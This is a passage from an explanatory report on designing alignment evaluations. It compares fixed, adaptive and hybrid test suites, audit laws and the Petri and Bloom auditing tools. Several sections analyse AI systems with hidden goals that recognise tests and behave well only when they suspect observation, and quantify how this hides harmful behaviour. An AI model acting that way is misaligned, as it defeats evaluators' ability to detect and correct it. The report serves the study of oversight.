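Conflicts of interest can also arise from who maintains a tool. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it has published Petri scores for its competitors' models. With version 3.0, it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said it did this to keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

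Because of the transfer, no AI company now decides alone which starting instructions, scoring rules and default settings come with the tool. According to *Inspect Petri*, the current version is a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute. But whoever runs an audit still chooses the auditor, the judge and the results to publish, so a developer testing its own model with a neutral tool keeps most of the discretion described above.

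### What the laws on independent audits require

Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

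Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor can therefore check that a developer ran a test for hidden goals if its framework promises one, but the audit probably won't cover goals if the framework doesn't mention them. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but after months of negotiation the final law did not include it.

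SB 315 requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to describe the audit's methodology in the report. Its audit provisions contain no rule on how to choose tests, but they affect who could recompute a result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removal of materials. The public gets a redacted report. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. An outsider may therefore learn that an audit was adaptive without seeing its log.

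California regulates the auditors. Under AB 1405, the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct audits that companies need to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes no rule on choosing tests, but several of its requirements would help someone checking an adaptive audit:

- Auditors must file a standard operating procedure that explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, though they may redact trade secrets.
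- Their reports must list matters within the scope of the audit that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their access.
- They must keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years.

The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". No such standard exists yet for attributing goals.

A companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme in which organizations independent of developers assess AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it became law on September 9, 2026, the same day as AB 1405. These organizations must have suitable expertise and use "credible methodologies", and working groups will help identify standards, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That work could produce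 a rule on choosing tests. DLA Piper mentions two other efforts at an earlier stage, a draft federal bill that would license such organizations and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. This comes closest to a rule on choosing tests, and it covers both fixed and adaptive ones, since a standardized protocol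 is usually fixed and adversarial testing usually adapts to the system.

### What publication costs

Publishing a suite is the simplest way to let others check it, but published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic gives this as one reason for building Bloom. A system trained on test scenarios may learn how to behave in them without changing its behavior elsewhere.

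The gridworld shows how much evidence publishing a test can destroy. Suppose there is an even chance that a published Scenario 1 grid was part of the agent's training, and that any agent trained on it takes the coin there 90% of the time, whatever it wants. An agent that wants the right-hand wall then takes the coin with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so one coin favors A (coins) over C (right-hand wall) by only 1.8 to one, down from nine to one. Repeating the trial hardly helps, because a wall-seeker trained on the grid takes the coin as often as a coin-seeker does. The ratio never exceeds two to one, however many coins the agent takes. One coin taken on a comparable unpublished grid would still favor A by nine to one, which is stronger evidence than any number of coins on the published grid.

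A system can also recognize a test it has never seen by its resemblance to other tests. This matters most if the system has a goal to hide, because it then has a reason to act as its developers intended whenever it suspects a test. In those scenarios, the hidden goal and the intended goal predict the same behavior, so the evaluator can't tell which one the system has. Suppose a system would show a harmful behavior in 10% of trials if it didn't suspect a test, but it recognizes 80% of trials as tests and behaves well in those. The behavior then appears in 2% of trials, and the evaluator needs 149 trials instead of 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

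Test recognition can also mislead evaluators about a system that isn't hiding anything, because the system might treat an obvious test as a game and misbehave more than it otherwise would.

### Auditor models that give themselves away

Even if a scenario is kept secret, the tested model can recognize it as a test when the auditor model behaves strangely. The auditor may play an implausible user or invent tool results that contradict each other. Anthropic's Petri 2.0 project tried to reduce such signs. Anthropic distinguishes cues that come from the task, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, from cues that come from a careless environment. The task cues have to stay because they give the tested model an opportunity to misbehave.

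The developers added a realism classifier, a model that reads each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and asks for a rewrite if the message is implausible. They also revised the starting instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing phrases that implied nobody was watching, and making the opportunities for bad behavior less obvious and moving them later in the conversation. They then ran Petri on ten models and compared the effects of each change alone and of both together.

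On Claude models, the two changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. The new instructions alone cut it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. If the two effects were independent, the combined drop would be about 51%, close to the observed drop, so the two changes seem to catch mostly different signs.

These figures count only cases in which a model stated that it was being tested. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unstated recognition too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. This gap matters a great deal when a system might have a goal to hide, because such a system would also have a reason not to say that it suspects a test. If unstated recognition fell by the same proportion, the system that recognized 80% of trials as tests would recognize 42%. Its harmful behavior would then appear in 5.8% of trials, so the evaluator would need 51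 trials instead of 149.

For most models, the rate of misbehavior stayed about the same. This doesn't establish that the models hadn't been hiding much, because two opposite effects could have canceled out. Some models may have behaved well only under observation and misbehaved more when they noticed fewer tests, while others may have misbehaved less because they noticed fewer temptations. The missed temptations, a side effect mentioned earlier, were most common with both changes in place.

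Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an optional add-on to Petri 3.0 that runs audits inside three real coding tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with their actual system messages and tool definitions. The auditor no longer writes these, so it can't get them wrong. It still invents the results of most tool calls, and those results may contradict each other. It also has less control over the scenario. The coding tools change with each release, so anyone who wants to rerun an audit would have to specify a particular version. The add-on's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, shows how to do this.

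### Limiting exposure

An evaluator can keep the scenarios private so that they stay out of public training data, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. She can reduce the need for trust by letting someone else draw a random sample for publication. If a tenth of the private scenarios are defective, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one defective scenario. Once published, those 30 scenarios can enter training data, so she has to replace them.

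The tests are also not fully private when the audit runs through the developer's servers, because the developer receives the full text of every scenario. An evaluator can keep the tests private only by running the model on hardware the developer doesn't control, or by getting the developer to agree not to keep the conversations.

An evaluator with private scenarios can still prove that she chose them before the test. She puts them in a file, runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. She should add random characters to the file first, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a short file and check the guess against the fingerprint. For an adaptive audit, the file should contain the selection and stopping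 rules, the auditor's instructions, the model versions, and the cutoffs for discarding conversations.

A commitment of this kind shows that the plan didn't change, but it isn't evidence that the plan was good. An evaluator could also commit to five plans and reveal only the one that produced the result she wanted. A public register that numbers every commitment would expose this, because readers could see that the other four plans were never revealed.

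Regenerating the scenarios for each audit removes most of the need for secrecy. The evaluator can publish the recipe, and even the old scenarios, because the next system will face new ones. But a recipe can enter training data too, and a system that has learned it may recognize the type of scenario. Scenarios generated by the same model may also share a recognizable style. The evaluator can test for contamination by running the old scenarios alongside new ones from the same recipe. If a system misbehaves in 5% of 200 published scenarios and 15% of 200 new ones, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. The most likely explanation is that the system has learned to behave well in the published ones.

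Educational testers have long dealt with the exposure of individual questions. An adaptive exam tends to give the same highly informative questions to many people, who can then describe them to others. In a standard method that J. Bradford Sympson and Rebecca Hetter proposed in 1985, each question has its own probability $k$ of being used when the selection rule picks it. Otherwise, the exam moves on to the next best question. Examiners set the values of $k$ by simulation so that no question reaches more than a chosen share of test-takers. If the rule would pick a question for 80% of people and the limit is 20%, $k$ is 0.25.

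The gridworld evaluator would need such a limit for Scenario 1, which her rule gives to every agent. She could build five versions of the grid and give each to a fifth of the agents. The limit makes testing somewhat less efficient, because some agents get the second-best scenario instead of the most informative one. But it also makes part of the selection random with known probabilities, which she can log and use to correct biased averages.

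Even with a limit, a bank of scenarios doesn't last long. If each audit draws 40 scenarios at random from a bank of 500, ten audits will have used about 57% of them at least once. Each exposure also reveals more than it would in an exam for people. A student remembers part of a question and may tell a few friends, but a developer whose servers handled the audit has the complete text and could train every later model on it. The evaluator should therefore limit how many developers see each scenario, and treat any scenario a developer has seen as unreliable for that developer's next model.

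## Designs that combine fixed and adaptive testing

An evaluator can let a system's answers guide one part of a test and fix the rest in advance. She can explore first and confirm afterwards, give every system some common scenarios, route systems between prebuilt blocks, publish a complete decision tree, or adapt only while she is building the test. These hybrids might combine the efficiency of adaptive testing with the error control and comparability of a fixed suite. In the gridworld, she can calculate how much of each advantage a hybrid keeps.

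### Exploration followed by confirmation

This design uses fresh trials, the earlier remedy for a single rate, to test a claim about the system's goal. The evaluator searches however she likes, then writes down the claim, the test scenarios, the number of trials and the pass mark. Only answers from the new trials count, so it doesn't matter if she followed hunches during the search or kept a poor log.

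Suppose she explores with one trial each of Scenarios 1 and 2, and the agent takes the coin in the first and the silver coin in the second. She then claims A (coins) and tests that claim with three fresh trials of each scenario. This is the same test used earlier to check for a single intended goal, and 94.5% of coin-seekers and 2.7% of gold-seekers pass it. Those rates hold however she arrived at the claim.

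The whole procedure takes eight trials. After two exploratory trials, she claims the right goal for 81% of agents, and 94.5% of those claims pass confirmation, so she confirms the right goal for 77% of agents. She confirms a wrong goal for 0.4% and reaches no conclusion for the other 23%. The nine-trial fixed suite identifies the right goal for 94.5% of agents and a wrong one for 5.5%. Confirmation therefore greatly reduces false claims but leaves many more agents without an answer.

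It also discards evidence. If she had logged every exploratory answer, she could have combined all eight answers in one likelihood, because her selection rule cancels. Discarding the early answers makes sense if the log is incomplete, or if she found a goal through the search that wasn't on her list, because she then wrote that hypothesis to fit those answers.

Gupta and colleagues recommend this order for language models, using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. Unlike Bloom, Petri lets its auditor write the opening words of the tested model's reply and roll back the conversation. If 10 of 100 independent Bloom conversations show the behavior, the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate is 5% to 18%.

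Bloom also has a pilot phase, in which users generate sample conversations, check whether they capture the intended behavior, and adjust the settings, often more than once. Because this phase is exploratory, its samples shouldn't count towards the final rate. Conversations in the final run still adapt to the tested model, so only Bloom's static mode comes close to a fixed confirmatory set.

One published use of Bloom resembles a confirmation of an earlier result. Anthropic had ranked four Claude models by how much they favor themselves as judges, and Gupta and colleagues then tested the same models with Bloom. Their evaluation, built from four example transcripts that followed the same pattern, put the models in the same order. This agreement is useful evidence because Bloom wrote new scenarios. However, all four examples came from Claude Sonnet 4, so the scenarios may expose that model's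 weaknesses better than those of the other three.

A confirmatory set's stated error rate holds for only one use. An evaluator who reruns the set on a gold-seeker until the claim passes has a 13% chance of a false confirmation within five attempts. Developers can cause the same problem even if they test each version of an agent only once. If they retrain a gold-seeking agent up to ten times without changing its goal, and stop at the first version that passes as a coin-seeker, they have a 24% chance of getting a pass. Running seven trials per scenario instead of three would bring that chance back down to 2.7%, but each version would then need 14 trials instead of six.

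### Anchor scenarios and an adaptive block

In this design, every system gets the same anchor scenarios, and the evaluator chooses the remaining trials adaptively. The evaluator can compare systems directly on their anchor answers, and also uses those answers as the starting point for the adaptive trials.

In the gridworld, the anchors could be one trial of each of the three scenarios. The evaluator then continues Scenario 1 until one outcome has come up twice. Depending on the result, she does the same in Scenario 2 or Scenario 3, counting the anchor answers. Scenario 1 takes 2.18 trials on average. The next scenario also takes 2.18, except for the 2.8% of agents whose majority in Scenario 1 was wrong. Those agents move at random in the next scenario and need 2.5 trials. The remaining scenario contributes only its anchor trial, so the average total is

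$$2.18 + (0.972 \times 2.18 + 0.028 \times 2.5) + 1 = 5.37.$$

Accuracy is 0.945, as in the nine-trial fixed suite, and every agent has faced all three scenarios.

One shared trial gives little basis for comparison, though. On a single trial of Scenario 2, a coin-seeker and a gold-seeker give the same answer 18% of the time, and two coin-seekers give different answers just as often. To check whether a scenario works the same way for two families of agents, the evaluator needs about 32 trials per family for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 90% and 60%.

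Splitting a fixed budget between anchors and adaptive search also makes each part weaker than it would be with the whole budget. An auditor with 400 conversations per model might reserve 100 for anchors. If a behavior occurs once in 500 attempts, her chance of finding it in the adaptive block falls from 55% to 45%. The comparison between models also becomes less precise. In the earlier paired example, 400 shared scenarios gave an interval of 1 to 9 percentage points for the difference between models. With 100 shared scenarios, the interval runs from −3 to 13.

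Educational testers avoid giving everyone the same anchors by using overlapping sets. *Introduction of multistage adaptive testing design in PISA 2018* (Yamamoto, Shin and Khorramdel, 2019) describes how this works in the reading test of PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-old students. Test developers grouped questions about the same material, such as a reading passage, into units and put each unit in several blocks. Two students may have no unit in common, but a chain of overlapping blocks connects them, so a statistical model can put all the answers on one scale. An AI evaluator could use the same method to show each scenario to fewer developers. Her comparisons would then depend on how well she had calibrated the link between scenarios, which isn't a concern when systems are compared directly on shared anchors.

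### Multistage suites

The six-trial adaptive suite in the gridworld is already a multistage suite, because the evaluator builds its three-trial blocks beforehand and uses the answers to the first block to choose the second.

PISA introduced multistage testing for reading in 2018. Answering every question would take a student more than six hours, according to NCES's *How does the PISA multi-stage adaptive test of reading work?*, so each student sees only part of the material. Most of that material had suited students in the middle of the scale, which made scores at either end less precise. Under the new design, each student starts with one of eight similar blocks of 7 to 10 questions. The computer classifies the result as low, medium or high and picks an easier or harder block of 12 to 15 questions. It repeats this for a final block, using the answers to both earlier ones. Students answer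 33 to 40 of the 245 questions in total.

The routing is partly random. A student with a low result has a 90% chance of an easier block and a 10% chance of a harder one. The odds are reversed for a student with a high result and even for one with a medium result. This randomness means that some strong students answer the easy questions and some weak students answer the hard ones, which helps analysts estimate how difficult each question is.

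A gridworld evaluator who copied the 90/10 rule would send a tenth of the agents that took the coin to Scenario 3, where she learns nothing about whether their goal is coins or gold. Her accuracy for individual agents would fall from 94.5% to about 90%. She could instead give every tenth agent the extra block as well. This would add an average of 0.3 trials per agent, lose no accuracy, and give her answers from both kinds of agent in both scenarios.

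PISA routes students using only computer-scored questions, because human graders can't work fast enough. Human-scored answers count later, in the estimate of the student's ability. An auditor could do the same by routing on events that software can check, such as whether the system sent a file, and adding human judgments of the transcripts afterwards. The route would still depend only on recorded answers, so she could ignore the routing when comparing goals.

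Yamamoto and colleagues simulated answers from 75,600 students in 12 fictitious countries to compare the multistage design with one that gave each student the same number of randomly chosen units. The multistage design reduced the standard error of a student's ability by about 4.5% on average, and by about 10% for the weakest and strongest students. Standard errors shrink with the square root of test length, so achieving the same reductions with a longer test would take roughly 10% and 23% more questions. The result comes from a single data set.

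The gain was larger in PIAAC, a survey of adult skills that chooses questions based on people's backgrounds as well as their earlier answers. Its multistage test was as informative as a non-adaptive test with 15% to 47% more questions, though part of that advantage probably came from the background information.

PISA's gain was modest partly because its hard and easy routes differed little in difficulty. This may be because a single unit could contain up to eight questions of varying difficulty. The designers also reduced the gain by giving a quarter of the students the last two stages in reverse order, so that slow readers wouldn't always miss the same questions. Without the reversal, the expected reduction in standard error was as high as 7%. A goal suite would also gain little from routing if its blocks resembled each other. For example, if each second-stage block in the gridworld mixed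 Scenarios 2 and 3, routing would save nothing.

The digital SAT, the US college admission test, uses a simpler version with two modules in each section. According to College Board's *How Scores Are Calculated*, the test now takes 2 hours and 14 minutes instead of 3 hours, with more time per question. College Board, which owns the test, claims that adaptive testing gives an accurate assessment in less time "with the same reliability". The total time saved doesn't show how much is due to routing rather than other changes to the test.

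### Routing and the analysis of answers

Routing creates patterns in the data that can cause false alarms in standard statistical checks. *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three blocks of one question each. Everyone answers question A, then those who get it wrong answer B and those who get it right answer C. Everyone who answers B has therefore got A wrong. A standard check for unexplained links between questions may then report a fault in the model, although the routing rule caused the pattern. The paper adjusts the check to allow for routing, and the adjusted check had a satisfactory false alarm rate in a simulation. The adjustments soon become difficult as the routing gets more complex.

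The same mistake causes the bias that Glas found in conditional maximum likelihood. That method compares each pattern of answers with all the others that have the same total score, and with routing, some of those patterns can't occur. Suppose students with at most $c$ correct answers in the first block go on to the easy block. In *Conditional statistical inference with multistage testing designs*, Zwitser and Maris gave the corrected probability of answers $x$ with total score $s$ for these students as

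$$P(x \mid s, \text{easy route}) = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i x_i b_i\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{c} \gamma_j(b^{(1)})\,\gamma_{s-j}(b^{(2)})}.$$

$x_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. The lists $b^{(1)}$ and $b^{(2)}$ hold the difficulties in the first and easy blocks, and $\gamma_j$ is the sum of the weights of all the ways to get exactly $j$ questions right in a block. The uncorrected formula differs only in that $j$ can exceed $c$, so it includes students whom the rule would have sent to the hard block.

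Zwitser and Maris tested the correction on 10,000 simulated students, whose abilities formed two clusters. The true average gap in difficulty between the easy and hard blocks was about 2.5. The uncorrected method's estimate was off by 0.36, and the corrected method's by 0.02. The marginal method, which can ignore routing but has to assume how ability is distributed, was off by 0.46 when they assumed a single bell curve. An evaluator could easily make a similarly wrong assumption about goals, because evaluators seldom know what share of systems has each goal.

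More stages don't necessarily help. When examiners use the same test to estimate how difficult its questions are, a finer routing rule leaves less information in the answers for estimating difficulty. Zwitser and Maris point out that, with their method, a test that adapts after every question leaves none. At some point, the added error in the difficulty estimates outweighs the benefit of matching questions more closely to students. Calibrating scenarios separately, for example on planted-goal models, avoids this trade-off but requires extra work.

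Routing can also make a simple model more accurate. In another of their simulations, students could answer one easy question correctly by guessing, which the model didn't allow for. The model failed statistical checks when everyone answered that question, but passed when only students with high scores in the first block answered it, because they rarely needed to guess. In the gridworld, the assumption that wall-seekers take the silver coin half the time could also be wrong, but a two-stage suite sends few wall-seekers to Scenario 2, so the error would have little effect.

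Free software now handles part of this analysis. According to a post on the blog *Dexterities* (2018), the R package dexterMST requires routing rules that depend on scores and are known before the test. *Estimating Item Parameters in Multistage Designs With the tmt Package in R* reports a later extension to probabilistic routing, the kind PISA uses. Neither approach would help if an auditor chose tests by following unrecorded hunches.

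### When the first stage sends a system the wrong way

In ability tests, misrouting does little harm. Yiğiter and Doğan (2023), in *The effect of test design on misrouting*, found that it wasn't a significant problem overall, although the test measured misrouted people less accurately. Most of these people were near the borderline between two blocks, where either block suits them fairly well. On the digital SAT, the range of scores open to a student depends on the second module, but College Board says that students in either module can still reach its college readiness benchmark.

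Goals have no borderline of this kind. If a coin-seeker slips twice in Scenario 1, the two-stage suite sends it to Scenario 3, where it moves at random, and the evaluator always names the wrong goal. This misrouting affects 2.8% of agents and accounts for about half of the suite's errors. A longer first stage helps, as Yiğiter and Doğan also found for ability tests. If the evaluator runs two more trials of Scenario 1 whenever the first three disagree, misrouting falls to 0.9% and accuracy rises to 96.4%. The change adds an average of 0.54 trials.

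An evaluator should also report how often misrouting happens. College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) includes tables on the accuracy and consistency of routing decisions. She could produce the same kinds of figures by running the first block several times on AI systems with planted goals.

### A decision tree published in advance

An evaluator can go further and publish the whole procedure as a tree before testing begins. The tree specifies which scenario follows each recorded answer, when testing ends, and which goal she will attribute to the system. The test still adapts to the system's answers, but she makes no choices once it starts.

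For the gridworld, the tree could repeat Scenario 1 until one outcome has come up twice, and then do the same with Scenario 2 after coins or Scenario 3 after walls. Scenario 1 can unfold in six ways. Three lead to Scenario 2 (coin-coin, coin-wall-coin and wall-coin-coin), and their mirror images lead to Scenario 3. The next scenario can also unfold in six ways, so the tree has 36 paths, and nine of them end with A (coins). For an agent that wants the right-hand wall, the total probability of those nine paths is

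$$(0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9) \times (0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.5^3) = 0.028 \times 0.5 = 0.014.$$

The same sum gives 0.027 for a gold-seeker and 0.945 for a coin-seeker. The average number of trials is 4.37. The earlier figure of 4.36 left out the extra trials that misrouted agents need.

Limiting the tree to six trials raises its error rate. Without the limit, the evaluator could repeat each scenario until one outcome led by two, and she would misread each scenario with probability 1/82, or 1.2%. Capping each scenario at three trials raises that to 2.8%.

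*Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2011) discusses this problem in pass/fail exams. A common procedure stops the exam when the likelihood ratio between a passing and a failing ability crosses a threshold, but examiners also need a maximum length. They often add one and keep the thresholds that were correct without it, so the true error rates can be much higher than the stated ones. Bartroff and colleagues instead set the maximum length and the permitted error rates first, then use simulation or numerical calculation to find thresholds that fit both. They allow a third to a half of the permitted error for early stops and keep the rest for the final question. Their method also works when questions are chosen adaptively, as long as each choice depends only on earlier answers.

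Outsiders can inspect a tree before the test, just as they can inspect a fixed suite. For example, they might notice that no path in the gridworld tree runs both Scenario 2 and Scenario 3. After the test, they can catch an evaluator who departed from her plan by checking whether the logged answers follow one of the 36 paths. PISA is close to this design, since Yamamoto and colleagues print the score thresholds for each block. Three-quarters of the students took a version with 64 possible routes, and the rest took one with 128.

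The error rates are exact only if the evaluator's table of probabilities is right. If agents act on their goal 80% of the time instead of 90%, the tree identifies the right goal for 80% of them instead of 94.5%. She could publish the error rates for several levels of reliability, so readers can see how much the rates depend on this assumption.

A complete tree is much harder to write for tests of language models. Even if an auditor sorted each reply into just three types, a 20-turn conversation would have about 3.5 billion paths. An evaluator can keep the tree small by scoring each conversation as one yes-or-no trial, so a test of up to eight conversations has at most 256 paths. The auditor model chooses its own messages within each trial. Outsiders can inspect the order of the scenarios but can't list what the tested system will read, and evaluators have to estimate the error rates from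 trials on models with known goals.

### A test tuned adaptively and then frozen

In the last of these designs, all adaptation happens before the real test. The evaluator tries scenarios on practice systems, keeps the ones that distinguish well between goals, revises the rest, and then freezes the suite so that every later system gets the same scenarios.

In the gridworld, this process might lead her to the earlier pair of Scenarios 1 and 4, which matches the two-stage suite in length and accuracy. Every agent faces both scenarios, so none can be routed to the wrong block.

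Tuning scenarios on a few practice trials can make them look more reliable than they are. Suppose an evaluator builds 20 candidate grids that each give the expected answer 80% of the time, and tries each one ten times on agents with planted goals. There is a 90% chance that at least one grid gives the expected answer all ten times. If she chooses two such grids for the fixed test, she may expect almost no errors, but three trials of each would identify the right goal only 80% of the time. She can avoid this by measuring the chosen grids again on fresh practice trials before she publishes an error rate.

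Bloom's judge is an example from alignment evaluation. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly refined the judge's instructions after reading transcripts where it had failed. Once the instructions were final, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. They note that these two probably did best partly because the instructions had been refined on their mistakes. Checking on separate transcripts gives a fair estimate of how well each judge does with these instructions, but a different judge might have done better with instructions tuned to it.

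Meridian Labs' Petri Bloom supports the same approach for scenarios by letting users edit the generated scenarios before running them. If users edit the scenarios after trying them on one model and then compare that model with others, the comparison has the bias described earlier for scenarios found by testing one model. A frozen suite also becomes outdated, as the fixed subset did in the ability tests by Balkır and colleagues.

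### The designs compared on the gridworld

The table compares these designs with the fixed suite and with full adaptation. Full adaptation here means deciding after every trial and repeating each scenario until one outcome leads by two, with no maximum. Each scenario takes 2.44 trials on average, or four if the agent is in the wrong scenario and moves at random. The average total is therefore

$$2.44 + \tfrac{81}{82} \times 2.44 + \tfrac{1}{82} \times 4 = 4.90,$$

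and the accuracy is $(81/82)^2$, or 97.6%.

| Design | Average trials | Most trials | Accuracy | Scenarios every agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 9 | 9 | 94.5% | 3 |
| Full adaptation | 4.90 | no limit | 97.6% | 1 |
| Two-stage suite | 6 | 6 | 94.5% | 1 |
| Published tree | 4.37 | 6 | 94.5% | 1 |
| Anchors, then adaptive block | 5.37 | 7 | 94.5% | 3 |
| Tuned and frozen pair (Scenarios 1 and 4) | 6 | 6 | 94.5% | 2 |

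On these figures alone, a hybrid can keep both advantages. The design with anchors uses 40% fewer trials than the fixed suite, with the same accuracy and the same three shared scenarios. Its routing rule is also simple enough to publish as a tree. The published tree uses fewer trials on average than the two-stage suite because it can stop within a block.

The table does not show how the designs perform with unreliable agents. If agents act on their goal only 80% of the time, accuracy falls to about 80% for every design in the table with a fixed limit. Full adaptation falls only to 89%, because it continues testing when answers conflict, and it still needs just 5.9 trials on average. An evaluator who sets a limit gives up this protection but knows the maximum number of trials in advance. When agents are 90% reliable, full adaptation takes more than six trials for about 9% of them.

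The number of shared scenarios also doesn't show how many matching trials the agents have. Any two agents have nine matching trials under the fixed suite, while the anchors guarantee only four, two of them in Scenario 1. To compare agents as precisely as the fixed suite does, the evaluator would have to add anchor trials until the design no longer saved any trials.

The designs also give different results for agents whose goals are missing from the list. For example, an agent that wants silver things may have no preference between the gold coin and the walls in Scenario 1. The fixed suite records three answers from this agent in Scenario 2, usually all silver. The published tree sends half of such agents to Scenario 3, where they move randomly, and attributes one of the wall goals to each. The anchored design records at least one Scenario 2 answer from every such agent, which is too little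 to reveal the pattern in a single agent but enough to show it across many.
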